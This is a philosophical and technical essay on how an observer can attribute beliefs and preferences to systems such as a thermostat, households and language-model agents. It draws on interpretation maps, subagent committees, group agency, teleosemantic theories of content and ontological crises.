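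The other half of the proof uses the thermostat. Suppose the readings are coin tosses, and each step brings success with probability 1/2 if the system has always heated after a cold reading and stayed off after a warm one, and with probability 0 otherwise. The thermostat is then certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy has some chance of breaking this rule before it succeeds, so the thermostat's policy is uniquely optimal.

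The same construction works for a jammed switch. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that optimal agents behave in some distinctive way, and say it challenges the method of Orseau and colleagues. The challenge is real but limited, because the invented environment contains a complete copy of the policy, so a method that favours short descriptions would give it a low prior probability. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this attribution would rarely be useful and that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

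They also prove that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system can change in nearly the way Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a system's first action succeeds with probability 0.9. To succeed on its second action, the system must choose A if the first succeeded and B if it failed, but it can't tell which happened. A would probably succeed now, but only the first success counts, so choosing A leaves the total probability of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. An optimal system therefore acts as if its first action had failed. An observer can describe the system as updating on an imaginary signal of failure, which McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering. Alternatively, the observer can attribute to it a belief that success happens at most once, and then ordinary Bayesian updating is enough.

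These results can fail when a system has limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. No other policy without memory does as well. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle, the absent-minded driver, to show that no beliefs attributed to the driver can update by value-laden filtering.

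### Whether a rock has the same beliefs

A sceptic can object that, with enough ingenuity, an observer could find any beliefs and goals in anything. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with finitely many states). For example, suppose that at four successive minutes a thermostat's contact is closed, closed, open and closed. At the same four times, a cooling rock is in four different physical states, r1 to r4. If an observer defines "closed" as r1, r2 or r4 and "open" as r3, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the thermostat. If going through the same sequence were enough to have the same beliefs, the rock would have any beliefs the thermostat has.

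David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also match what would have happened under other conditions. If the third reading had been cold, the thermostat's contact would have stayed closed, but the rock would still have been in r3, which counts as "open". Chalmers conceded that a rock with parts that act like a clock and a dial could meet this requirement for simple automata without inputs. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have separate parts that correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

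The consistency condition already applies to every reading that the belief allows, whether or not that reading occurs, so an observer can't interpret the rock as learning the room's temperature from readings. The rock moves from r2 to r3 whatever the reading is, so the updated belief must be the same for every allowed reading, and the readings can't be evidence of anything. The observer can still interpret the rock as knowing the time, with r1 meaning the first minute, r2 the second, and so on. That isn't absurd, since someone could use a cooling rock as a crude clock.

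Chalmers's reply is much less effective for preferences. Any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and input can be interpreted as updating its beliefs correctly and acting optimally. In this interpretation, the hidden condition is a copy of the machine's own state that changes by the same rule, and each state of the machine means certainty that the copy is in that state. These beliefs always update correctly. The reward is 1 for the output the machine actually gives in each state and 0 for any other. Since the outputs don't affect the copy, the machine's policy is the best one. The interpretation also matches what the machine would do under every other input, because it copies the whole mechanism. Requiring separate parts doesn't help, because the copy can have them too.

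Under this interpretation, the thermostat wants to heat whenever its contact is closed, and closing the contact turns on the heater. The goal therefore adds nothing to a description of the mechanism, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner adds nothing to that of a policy.

### Where a machine could store a preference

An observer could exclude such goals by requiring the preference to correspond to a particular part of the machine. In a thermostat, the obvious candidate is the dial, which someone can turn without changing anything else. The dial stores a target because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with the dial's setting, and so runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. A dimmer switch has a similar knob, but the knob stores only an instruction. The dimmer doesn't compare the room's brightness with the knob's position, so it does nothing if one of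 two bulbs fails.

Even with a dial, it can be hard to separate the goal from a belief, because the contact responds only to the difference between the reading and the setting. When someone turns the dial from 20 to 17, one observer could say that the thermostat now wants 17 degrees, and another that it still wants 20 but believes the room is 3 degrees warmer than it is. The first description is better if something else also uses the reading. For example, if the sensor drives a display that shows 18 degrees before and after someone turns the dial, the belief about the temperature has not changed. Without a display, there is less reason to choose between the descriptions. The occupant's belief that the room is cold is much easier to separate from what they want, because it affects what they say and wear as well as how they set the dial.

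Many learning systems store estimates of value instead of a target. The critic in the actor-critic system, for example, stored a predicted reward for each button. These numbers rank the options, so they look more like a preference than a dial setting does. But they depend on how the world works as well as on what the system is learning to obtain. When the electrician swapped the wires, the critic had to learn new numbers even though the reward for warmth had not changed.

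The earlier calculation for the two-state thermostat shows the same problem. If heating always warmed a cold room, instead of half the time, the value of a warm room would rise from 8.45 to 9.09 and that of a cold room from 6.73 to 8.08. The gap would shrink from 1.72 to 1.01. An observer who read preferences directly from these values would conclude that the system now cared less about warmth, even though only the heater had improved.

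Some machines have no separate part that stores a goal. For example, a simple thermostat without a dial may have a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and opens the contact at 20 degrees. The strip is both the sensor and the only thing that determines the switching temperature. Biehl and Virgo's definition can still attribute a goal to this thermostat, but a definition that requires a separate store can't. That requirement might also exclude a person whose preferences are spread across the brain, so the lack of a separate store is weak evidence that a system has no preferences.

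Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also look inside a system, because they think behaviour can be misleading. They argue that an agent's own activity must change its rule for turning inputs into outputs. Their examples put "on/off" thermostats in a class without memory and "bang bang" thermostats in a class with memory but fixed rules, although engineers commonly use both names for the same kind of controller. Neither class meets the condition. A thermostat with a dial doesn't meet it either, because a person has to turn the dial and the thermostat's own activity doesn't change the rule.

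But their condition also seems to exclude a chess program that stores a score for each position, compares the possible moves and never changes its rules. The condition concerns whether a system adapts, not whether it ranks outcomes. The thermostat that tests its heating unit every morning would probably meet it, even if no part of the thermostat stored a target.

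## Parts, wholes and overlapping candidates

Most of the tests described so far examine one candidate at a time, and several candidates in the same room can pass the same test. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, for example, gave the thermostat and the heating system equal scores. An occupant might also pass, as might some part of the occupant's mind and the occupant's household. Wentworth's program would then print a long list of overlapping subsystems. Someone who wanted to satisfy those subsystems' preferences would have to know whether the list described many agents or the same agent many times.

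### Near-duplicates

Philosophers call the simplest form of this difficulty the problem of the many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* introduces it with David Lewis's example of a cloud. A cloud's water droplets thin out gradually, so many sets of droplets that differ only at the edges are equally good candidates for being the cloud. Where there seemed to be one cloud, there are millions if every set counts, or none if each set disqualifies the others. The same reasoning applies to a rusty nail or a person shedding skin.

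Peter Unger published the puzzle in 1980, and he insists that it does not depend on vagueness. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, he considers one droplet at the far left of the cloud and another at the far right. Two candidates share all their droplets except that one has the left droplet and the other has the right. They can have the same mass and volume, so even a very precise standard for being a cloud may not favour either.

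A search for agents produces many overlapping candidates in the same way. Suppose a thermostat and the space around it fill a region of 20 cells. The region has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. If the best candidate has 12 cells, 20 other subsets differ from it by one cell and 190 differ by two. Those that leave out part of the sensor won't work, but those that only add a little dust or air will work just as well. If the other eight cells contain only dust and air, 2⁸ = 256 subsets contain the whole working thermostat.

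Oesterheld's sum gives each of these subsets its own term. If each one scores 8/9 when the room is at 20 degrees, as the thermostat did in the earlier example, together they add about 228 to the total. An identical thermostat with only three such cells around it has eight near-duplicates and adds about 7. The first thermostat therefore counts 32 times as much as the second because there is more dust around it. This would do no harm if every agent had the same number of near-duplicates, because the total would then be larger by a fixed factor. Dividing each of the eight cells in two would raise the number of subsets from 256 to 65,536, although nothing in the room had changed.

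### Counting overlapping candidates

The program could keep only the best-scoring candidate and discard everything that overlaps it. Some philosophers similarly hold that only one of the sets of droplets makes up an object. Ned Markosian treats this as a brute fact, with no explanation, and Terence Horgan objects that such facts are not credible. A score would at least provide an explanation. Unger's pairs of droplets show that exact ties are possible, but they matter little when the tied candidates differ by a speck of dust, since both would have the same preferences. More seriously, the rule also discards candidates that differ in important ways. If a household scored slightly higher than each of its members, the program would report the household's preferences and discard its members as candidates.

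Another option is to keep all the candidates but count them in a way that allows for overlap. Lewis points out that people already do this. If someone draws both diagonals of a square and asks how many triangles there are, "four" is a reasonable answer, although each pair of neighbouring small triangles also forms a larger one. The person answering is counting only triangles that don't overlap. For the thermostat, this would mean giving each of the 256 near-duplicates a weight of 1/256, so that together they contribute 8/9.

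The hard part is deciding how much overlap to allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that someone can have three ways to get to the office even if all three begin at the same front door. Similarly, two thermostats in different rooms might share one large heater, with one set to 17 degrees and the other to 20. The two heating systems consist mostly of the same matter but can conflict, and reducing their weight for shared matter alone would hide that conflict. If shared preferences were enough to reduce weight, two strangers who both like 20 degrees would count as one person. A sensible rule would probably have to reduce the weight only of candidates that share both matter and preferences.

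A theorist can also accept that the boundary is vague. According to supervaluationism, a statement about an object with a vague boundary is true if it is true for every acceptable way of drawing that boundary. "The occupant prefers 20 degrees to 15" is true because it holds whichever flakes of skin we include. "The occupant contains an even number of atoms" is neither true nor false, because it holds for some acceptable boundaries and not others. There is still only one occupant, so the program doesn't need to add up near-duplicates.

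*Many Many Problems* (Weatherson 2003) discusses four papers that criticise the supervaluationist solution. In one of them, Neil McKinnon argues that nobody can give a plausible account of which boundaries are acceptable. For a program, the acceptable boundaries might be those that reach a minimum score, but someone would have to choose that minimum. According to *Too Many Cats* (Jones 2010), Lewis turned Unger's puzzle into one about vagueness, so a solution to Lewis's version may not solve Unger's. Supervaluationism also helps only when the acceptable candidates agree. If the occupant and the household want different temperatures, we would not want to treat that disagreement as vagueness about where the occupant ends.

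How much the number of candidates matters depends on what a preference is. Unger finds it harmless to say that he has billions of overlapping digestive systems, all digesting the same chocolate, because this is little more than a choice of words, but he finds it incredible that billions of overlapping thinkers are all tasting it. If a preference is only a pattern in behaviour, it resembles digestion, and we can count in whichever way is most convenient. If satisfying a preference matters because someone experiences the result, we need to know how many people are experiencing it. Unger uses the contrast to challenge the view that people are wholly physical, but one could equally conclude that the number of experiences doesn't grow with the number of sets of particles that produce them.

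### A committee whose members have vetoes

Smaller agents inside a larger one are harder to handle than near-duplicates because they may want different things. Wentworth (2019) argues in *Why Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences is naturally described as a group of these smaller agents, or subagents.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a thermostat that can be set to 17, 20 or 23 degrees, and either of them can veto a change. These are their utilities, which have the same pattern as in one of Wentworth's later examples about pizza toppings:

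| Setting | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 17 degrees | 1 | 2 |
| 20 degrees | 2 | 3 |
| 23 degrees | 3 | 1 |

Ana and Ben both prefer 20 to 17, so they will always agree to move the dial from 17 to 20. Ben vetoes any move to 23, and Ana vetoes any move away from it. An observer who sees only the dial would conclude that the household prefers 20 to 17 but won't move to 23 or away from it.

No utility function describes this behaviour. If having no preference between two settings meant they were equally good, 17 would be as good as 23 and 23 as good as 20. Then 17 would be as good as 20, but the household prefers 20. The household also isn't indifferent, since an indifferent person would accept a free change in either direction. Yet its preferences never form a cycle, so nobody can make it pay repeatedly to return to where it started.

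Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member has a complete ranking, and the committee makes a change only if it leaves no member worse off. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for this household. The same method covers systems whose choices depend on their history. In a financial market, for example, different sequences of trades leave wealth distributed differently among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can therefore make different choices, even though every trader has a fixed utility function.

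This result guarantees that a description exists, but not that the system has parts matching it. Someone living alone could produce the same record as Ana and Ben by always keeping the present setting unless another is clearly better. Wentworth also makes an empirical guess that people do resemble committees. He expects that an AI system calculating preferences from a complete brain scan would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one.

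### Why a committee might become one agent

Wentworth later withdrew part of the argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he accepts Nate Soares's objection that a committee with incomplete preferences passes up gains that all its members would like, and so has a reason to complete its preferences.

Suppose that on half of all days the dial starts at 17 and the household gets one chance to change it to 23. On the other days it starts at 23 and the only possible change is to 20. Ben vetoes the first change and Ana vetoes the second, so the dial stays at 17 on half the days and at 23 on the other half. Ana's average utility is 2 and Ben's is 1.5.

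If Ana and Ben sign a contract in which each gives up that veto, the dial is at 23 on half the days, as before, and at 20 instead of 17 on the other half. Both of them wanted that change. Ana's average rises to 2.5 and Ben's to 2. The household now ranks 20 first, 23 second and 17 third, so a single utility function describes it.

The numbers in this example balance exactly. If chances to move from 23 to 20 came up more often, Ana would lose too many days at 23. The general solution is to randomize the contract, so that each member's veto lapses with a probability chosen to keep the expected time at 23 the same. For the contract to appeal to everyone, the members must have similar expectations about which changes will come up. They must also think ahead and be able to keep the agreement. Wentworth notes that his original model is inconsistent here, because its members ignore the future when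 they accept or reject a change but consider it when they sign.

The contract affects what a search for agents would find. Before Ana and Ben sign, no utility function fits the household. Afterwards one does, although neither of them has changed their mind about any temperature. If they forget the contract or refuse to honour it, only Ana and Ben remain candidates. Wentworth's program would have to include conditions like the contract being remembered and honoured in a utility function's range of validity.

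### Whose preferences are the person's

The programmer Wei Dai proposed a model of the mind in which the unconscious part is the master and the conscious part is the slave. The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power, but it can't act. It influences the conscious part through pleasure and pain and by changing its values. The conscious part controls everything the person does and says, and knows nothing about this arrangement.

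Suppose the unconscious part gives someone a passion for number theory because mathematical success would bring status. The person honestly says they love mathematics for its own sake. If politics later offers more status, the passion fades and a passion for politics replaces it, for no reason the person can see. The model would also explain why some people sincerely seek power to help others but lose interest in helping once they have it.

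Dai asked whose preferences we should extract from such a mind. If we treat the person as a single agent, the unconscious goals seem fundamental, and the love of mathematics is only a means to them. If we count only the conscious part, the answer depends on the day we ask. We could also look for a compromise between the two parts, but Dai was unsure what would justify one.

Kenton and colleagues' test favours the unconscious part, because that part changes the person's interests when they stop bringing status, much as a designer would change a thermostat that stopped keeping people warm. The conscious part is like a thermostat whose dial someone else turns. But most people would resist this conclusion about a person, even if they accept it about a thermostat. The conscious part can compare outcomes, give reasons, and object to how its interests arose. If preferences are judgements that explain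 choices, the mathematician prefers mathematics, whatever process produced the judgement.

Armstrong's agenda takes account of meta-preferences, which suggests another way to decide. Some mathematicians who learned where their interests came from might want to keep them, and others might want to be free of them. But only the conscious part can say which, so using its answer already gives it more authority than the unconscious part. Someone who wanted to help the mathematician would still have to choose between offering a quiet office and offering a prize.

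### Groups as agents

If parts of a person can be candidates, so can groups of people. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that we can't infer from those of their members one question at a time. Their argument starts from the fact that majority voting can produce inconsistent results.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third occupant, Carla, agree that the heater should run if and only if the room is cold and they can afford to heat it. They vote on whether the room is cold, whether they can afford to heat it, and whether the heater should run.

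| | Is the room cold? | Can we afford to heat it? | Should the heater run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each occupant gives consistent answers, but the majority answers are inconsistent when taken together. The household has decided that the room is cold, that it can afford heat, and that the heater should stay off, even though it accepts a rule under which the heater should be on.

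List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. When questions are connected like these, no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of opinions, give each member equal influence, treat every question the same way, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A group that wants to act consistently therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. It might vote only on whether the room is cold and whether heating is affordable, and use those answers to decide whether to run the heater. The heater would then run, although two of the three occupants think it shouldn't.

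In that case "the household wants the heater on" is true, but it doesn't summarise what most of the members want. The sentence also helps to predict what the household will do next, such as paying the bill. A sceptic can reply that the group adds nothing, because the members' votes and the procedure together determine the result. But the thermostat's parts and their arrangement also determine what it does, and Ana's brain cells determine what she does, so this objection would rule out every candidate except the smallest particles.

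Whether a group's preferences should count in addition to its members' is a separate question. Oesterheld's sum would include both. The household's goal came from its members' opinions, so counting that goal as well may count some opinions twice. If our concern is welfare, leaving it out would lose little, since nobody seems to suffer when a household, as distinct from its members, fails to get what it wants. But someone predicting the household's behaviour would have to include it.

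### When every member gains from joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when all the members of a composite agent are better off for belonging to it. They borrow from the free energy tradition the idea that an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. An agent with distribution P_i acts by drawing outcomes from P_i, and the utility it gets from outcome o is log P_i(o). If member i has weight β_i, the composite agent has the distribution

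P(o) = (1/Z) · P_1(o)^β_1 · P_2(o)^β_2 · …

where the weights add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the members' utilities. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

With only two outcomes, members who differ can't all gain. Let x_i be the probability that member i gives to a warm room and x the probability that the composite gives to it. Member i's gain is

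(x − x_i) · ln[x_i / (1 − x_i)].

If one member gives warmth 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, the composite with equal weights gives it about 0.79. The member at 0.6 gains 0.08 and the member at 0.9 loses 0.25. The composite always gives warmth a value between those of its two members. If one member leans towards warmth and the other towards cold, both lose.

A third outcome can change this. In the next example, based on a construction from the paper, both members have the same favourite temperature but different second choices.

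| Temperature | First member | Second member | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 degrees | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 20 degrees | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| 23 degrees | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Each member has an expected utility of about −0.33 acting alone and about −0.20 in the composite. Each strongly dislikes the other's second choice, so the composite rarely chooses either one, and the room is at 20 degrees more often. If the composite instead averaged the members' probabilities, its distribution would be 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and each member's expected utility would fall to −0.56. Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging, which they compare to choosing a dictator at random, can never benefit some members without harming others.

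The gain in the table depends heavily on the assumption that agents act by drawing from their distributions. A member who could choose 20 degrees every time would get ln 0.899 ≈ −0.11, which is better than they would get from the composite. The theorem is about agents that can't reliably do what they like best. The definition of utility is also questionable outside this setting, since someone may be almost certain that it will rain without wanting it to.

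Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of the agent's own subagents loses. For example, a household might gain by joining a heating scheme for the whole building, even though one member, Ben, would have been better off if the household had stayed out. A theory that counts only the gains of the largest agents would leave out Ben's loss.

A composite's behaviour also doesn't show what its parts are. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. An agent that gives warm and cold a probability of 0.5 each may combine one part that gives warmth 0.9 with another that gives it 0.1, or parts that give it 0.6 and 0.4. The same probabilities could therefore come from strong internal conflict, mild conflict or none. An observer would have to look inside the agent to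 find out which, and would face the problems of interpretation described earlier.

### Candidates in a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. A company can turn one into an assistant by giving it instructions, a memory and tools such as web search. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is unusually hard to say what the agent is in such a system. In their view, a person's body and unified mind help identify the person over time, and law and institutions do the same for a corporation, but a language-model agent has nothing equally stable to identify it.

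Perrier and Bennett set out four conditions that something must meet before we can treat it as an agent. We must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings (identifiability). It must remain the same agent during a single run (continuity) and from one run to another (persistence). Its descriptions, goals and actions must not contradict one another (consistency). They don't claim that these conditions are enough for agency, since many ordinary objects meet them too.

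Suppose a company uses a language model to control the heater, with a written instruction to keep the room at 20 degrees. At least four things might have the preference for 20 degrees:

| Candidate | What would carry the preference | How it could be lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the fixed numbers that training produced | A tendency to follow temperature instructions | Further training |
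| A running instance, meaning one conversation and its text | The instruction in that text | Someone deletes or shortens the text |
| The character the model presents | The tastes of, say, a thrifty caretaker | A prompt asks for a different character |
| The model with its memory and tools | A stored note of the target | Someone edits the note |

The same weights can run thousands of heaters at once, some instructed to keep the room at 17 degrees and others at 20. The weights are more like a thermostat that prefers whatever temperature the dial shows than like an agent that wants both temperatures. The running instance has a definite target but may last only a few minutes. If someone copies the stored note into a system with a different model, the new system has the same target but different weights. Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto's notebook would support including the note in the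 agent, at least while the model relies on it.

Perrier and Bennett are sceptical of all these candidates. Their simplest case is a model that answers one prompt and keeps no record. An observer has only one piece of text as evidence, and can't use it to separate the agent from the model, the user's prompt or the environment the text describes. Adding the earlier conversation to each prompt makes the answers more coherent, but the model still remembers nothing, and whoever selects or summarises that conversation partly determines whether the agent seems to persist. Perrier and Bennett think memory and tools reduce these problems but don't remove them.

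This argument is convincing about the weights alone, but less so about the larger system. A person with a poor memory may also depend on what other people tell them about yesterday, but we don't conclude that the person has no preferences. Even if someone can change a system's preferences by editing its memory, it doesn't follow that the system had none before the edit.

Lee and colleagues pick a much smaller candidate for the agent, the model's distribution over the next piece of text at a single step. Its subagents may include characters that emerged during training. Their rule for combining subagents suits typical networks, because adding scores in the last layer has the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

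They use this model to explain the Waluigi effect, a reported tendency for training a model to be helpful to make the opposite character easier to bring out. The effect is named after a video-game villain who is the hero Luigi's counterpart. Suppose a friendly character gives a kind reply a probability of 0.9, a hostile one gives it 0.1 and a neutral one gives it 0.5. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the composite gives it 0.5. If training raises the friendly character's weight to 0.3 but the composite's behaviour must stay exactly the same, the hostile character's weight must also rise to 0.3 and the neutral one's must fall to 0.4. If the behaviour may change slightly, the hostile character's weight can rise by less, and if it may change freely, that weight need not rise at all. The effect therefore depends on the requirement that the model's overall behaviour stay close to what it was.

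Lee and colleagues also prove that, in their model, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the friendly one, for the same small overall change. The characters are components of a probability model, and the theorems hold whether or not these components match identifiable mechanisms in a trained network. So the theory describes how such characters would behave as candidates, but doesn't establish that any particular network contains them.

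Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how stable these systems are before, during and after deployment. They give two reasons to expect instability. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and small changes in wording can also change the answer a great deal. Suppose a model chooses 20 degrees over 17 in 80 per cent of fresh conversations. The chance that ten conversations all end with 20 is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, but the weights still have a stable tendency towards 20. If rewording the question lowers the figure from 80 to 20 per cent, the weights may have no preference of their own between the two temperatures. An experimenter would therefore need to repeat each wording many times and then compare wordings, characters and stored memories separately. A preference that survived new wordings but changed with the character would belong to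 the character, and one that followed the stored note from one model to another would belong to the larger system.

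## What a system's preferences are about

Even after a search identifies one candidate, such as the thermostat, its preferences may be hard to describe. A utility function needs a domain, the set of outcomes it assigns numbers to. The thermostat's outcomes could be sensor readings, air temperatures, or degrees of comfort for the occupant. On an ordinary day all three rise and fall together, so watching the thermostat doesn't show which one it has a preference about.

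### An ice cube on the sensor

Suppose the air and the dial are both at 20 degrees, and someone puts an ice cube on the sensor. The reading falls to 5 degrees and the heater comes on. An hour later the air has reached 28 degrees, and the reading has risen to 12 as the ice melts.

| What the thermostat might prefer | Its mistake | Effect of an hour's heating |
|---|---|---|
| A reading of 20 degrees | None | Better, because the reading rose from 5 to 12 |
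| Air at 20 degrees | It takes the room to be cold | Worse, because the air rose from 20 to 28 |
| A comfortable occupant | It takes the occupant to be cold | Worse for most people, better for someone who has just come in from the snow |

The thermostat does the same thing whenever the reading and the dial are the same, whatever the air temperature. This doesn't favour the first row for the thermostat in particular, because every agent, including the occupant, can respond only to what reaches its senses. If a broken thermometer shows 10 degrees, the occupant may put on a jumper in a warm room, and nobody concludes that the occupant only ever cared about thermometers. A better reason for treating the two differently is that the occupant would take the jumper off after learning that the thermometer was broken, whereas the thermostat has no way to learn about the ice.

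Interpretation maps don't determine what a system's preferences are about either, because the hidden condition in such a map could be the temperature of the air or of the sensor.

### The frog and the bar magnet

Philosophers of mind ask the same question about beliefs, perceptions and desires, and use the word "content" for what a mental state is about. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This theory has trouble explaining mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because paper caused the thought, the theory implies that the thought means "cat or crumpled paper", so the person has made no mistake. Similarly, the thermostat's "cold" state would mean "cold air or ice on the sensor", so it would be correct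 even when ice caused it.

Teleological theories explain how mistakes are possible by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. The standard example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The frog gets fed because most such things in its habitat are edible. When it snaps at something inedible, it has made a mistake if its visual state means "food", but not if that state means "small, dark, moving thing".

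Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He noticed that this can leave open what the state represents. Oxygen kills some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets inside the bacteria have misled them if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet plays the same part as the ice cube in the thermostat room.

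Dretske's first solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. The occupant can learn to recognise cold from frost on the window, a neighbour's coat or a weather report. No fixed list covers every sign the occupant could learn to use, so the belief is about the cold, not the signs. The bacteria and the thermostat can't learn, so this account leaves open what their states represent. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which makes every creature's list finite. The requirement also seems to rule out mistakes by senses that work from birth, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

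Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives the example of a monkey's call, where the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. This system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan takes the frog's visual state to mean that there is frog food there. Critics reply that the food also had to be free of infection and that no crow could be standing by, so the content could become absurdly detailed if it included every such condition.

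Karen Neander's theory gives the other answer for the frog. Its visual system can't respond to nutrients, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. Selection did favour frogs that responded to small, dark, moving things, and Neander takes these to be the content. She adds a rule to rule out patterns of light in the eye as the content. The frog responds to light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the state is about the object.

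We can extend both theories to the thermostat if we let the choices of designers and buyers stand in for natural selection. Its state is about the air under Neander's rule, because designers made the sensor respond to its own temperature as a means of responding to the air's. It may be about comfort under Millikan's, since people would have stopped buying thermostats that left them uncomfortable. Neither theory favours the view that the state is about the sensor's reading. But the content of the thermostat's state now depends on what designers and buyers wanted, and the theories can't explain those wants in the same way without circularity.

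The two approaches also disagree about desires. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski thinks it represents red, because if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would go towards it. His reading better predicts what the kimu do, while Millikan's explains why creatures like them exist. Prediction seems the more relevant test for finding out what the kimu prefer.

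On David Papineau's theory, a desire is for the effect that led natural selection to favour it. A desire for food is then for food, but a desire for sex might be for babies. The theory also has trouble with a desire that nobody has had before, such as wanting to dance round a magnolia tree with carrots for horns, because selection cannot have acted on it. Papineau can reply that new desires get their content from older concepts, but he then has to explain why only some desires work this way.

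### A duplicate with no history

The best-known objection to these theories is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. By coincidence, some particles collide and form Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks like Davidson, and even Davidson's family can't tell them apart. But nothing selected or designed Swampman's parts, so they have no functions, and teleological theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs or desires.

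Some defenders of the view that a desire needs the right history try to weaken the intuition against it. Dretske describes an accidental copy of his old car whose fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. The gauge was never for anything, so it isn't failing to do its job, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Others compare content with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition wouldn't be water, and a state without the right history might likewise only resemble a desire.

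These replies are more convincing about gauges than about people. A duplicate of the room's occupant would shiver, complain and turn up the dial. Many philosophers think a person's feelings depend only on their present physical state, in which case the duplicate would feel cold too. It's hard to accept that it could feel miserably cold without wanting to be warmer. Dretske avoids this result by denying that such a duplicate would be conscious.

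If preferences depend on history, Wentworth's program would also need the room's past as input, including the factory and perhaps the evolution of the occupant's ancestors. A simulation of the room's present state would not be enough, because two subsystems with identical particles could have different preferences.

### The pointers problem

People's preferences are mostly about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, calls these latent variables in the person's model of the world. He assumes that the person reasons perfectly and has a sharp boundary, so the difficulty he describes would remain even if we knew where the agent ends.

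People care about how things actually are, not just about their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out. But people's preferences aren't about complete physical states, since people had preferences long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. These two facts are hard to combine, but they suggest that the inputs to a person's utility function are the real state of the world, described in terms that exist only in that person's model.

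Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the environment, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some cases, such as trees, look manageable. Examining one tree tells us something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover that trees form a pattern. Other variables correspond to nothing because the person's model is wrong.

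Suppose the occupant heats the spare bedroom so that a grandmother's ghost will be comfortable. An AI that adopts the occupant's model will go on heating an empty room. An AI that uses a better model has no variable for the ghost's comfort, so the occupant's utility function gives it no number to maximise. The AI may understand what the word "ghost" means and still not know what to do when there are none. It could ask what the occupant would want after giving up the belief, but people might answer differently. One might want to save the electricity, and another might keep the room warm in the grandmother's memory.

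Behaviour is even less informative here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows for irrational planners. Wentworth's person is perfectly rational, but their choices can't reveal whether they care about strangers whose lives those choices never affect. Their choices also can't show how they would value an outcome that differs from their estimate of it.

### Translating a utility function

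An agent faces a version of this problem when its own model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. In one of his examples, an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms, so its goal no longer has a definite meaning in the model it uses to plan.

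De Blanc proposes a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new utility of a state s is U(φ(s)). If the map is uncertain, the new utility is an average of U over the possible old states. To choose φ, he introduces a second map in the other direction and looks for the pair under which each model best reproduces the other's behavior. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

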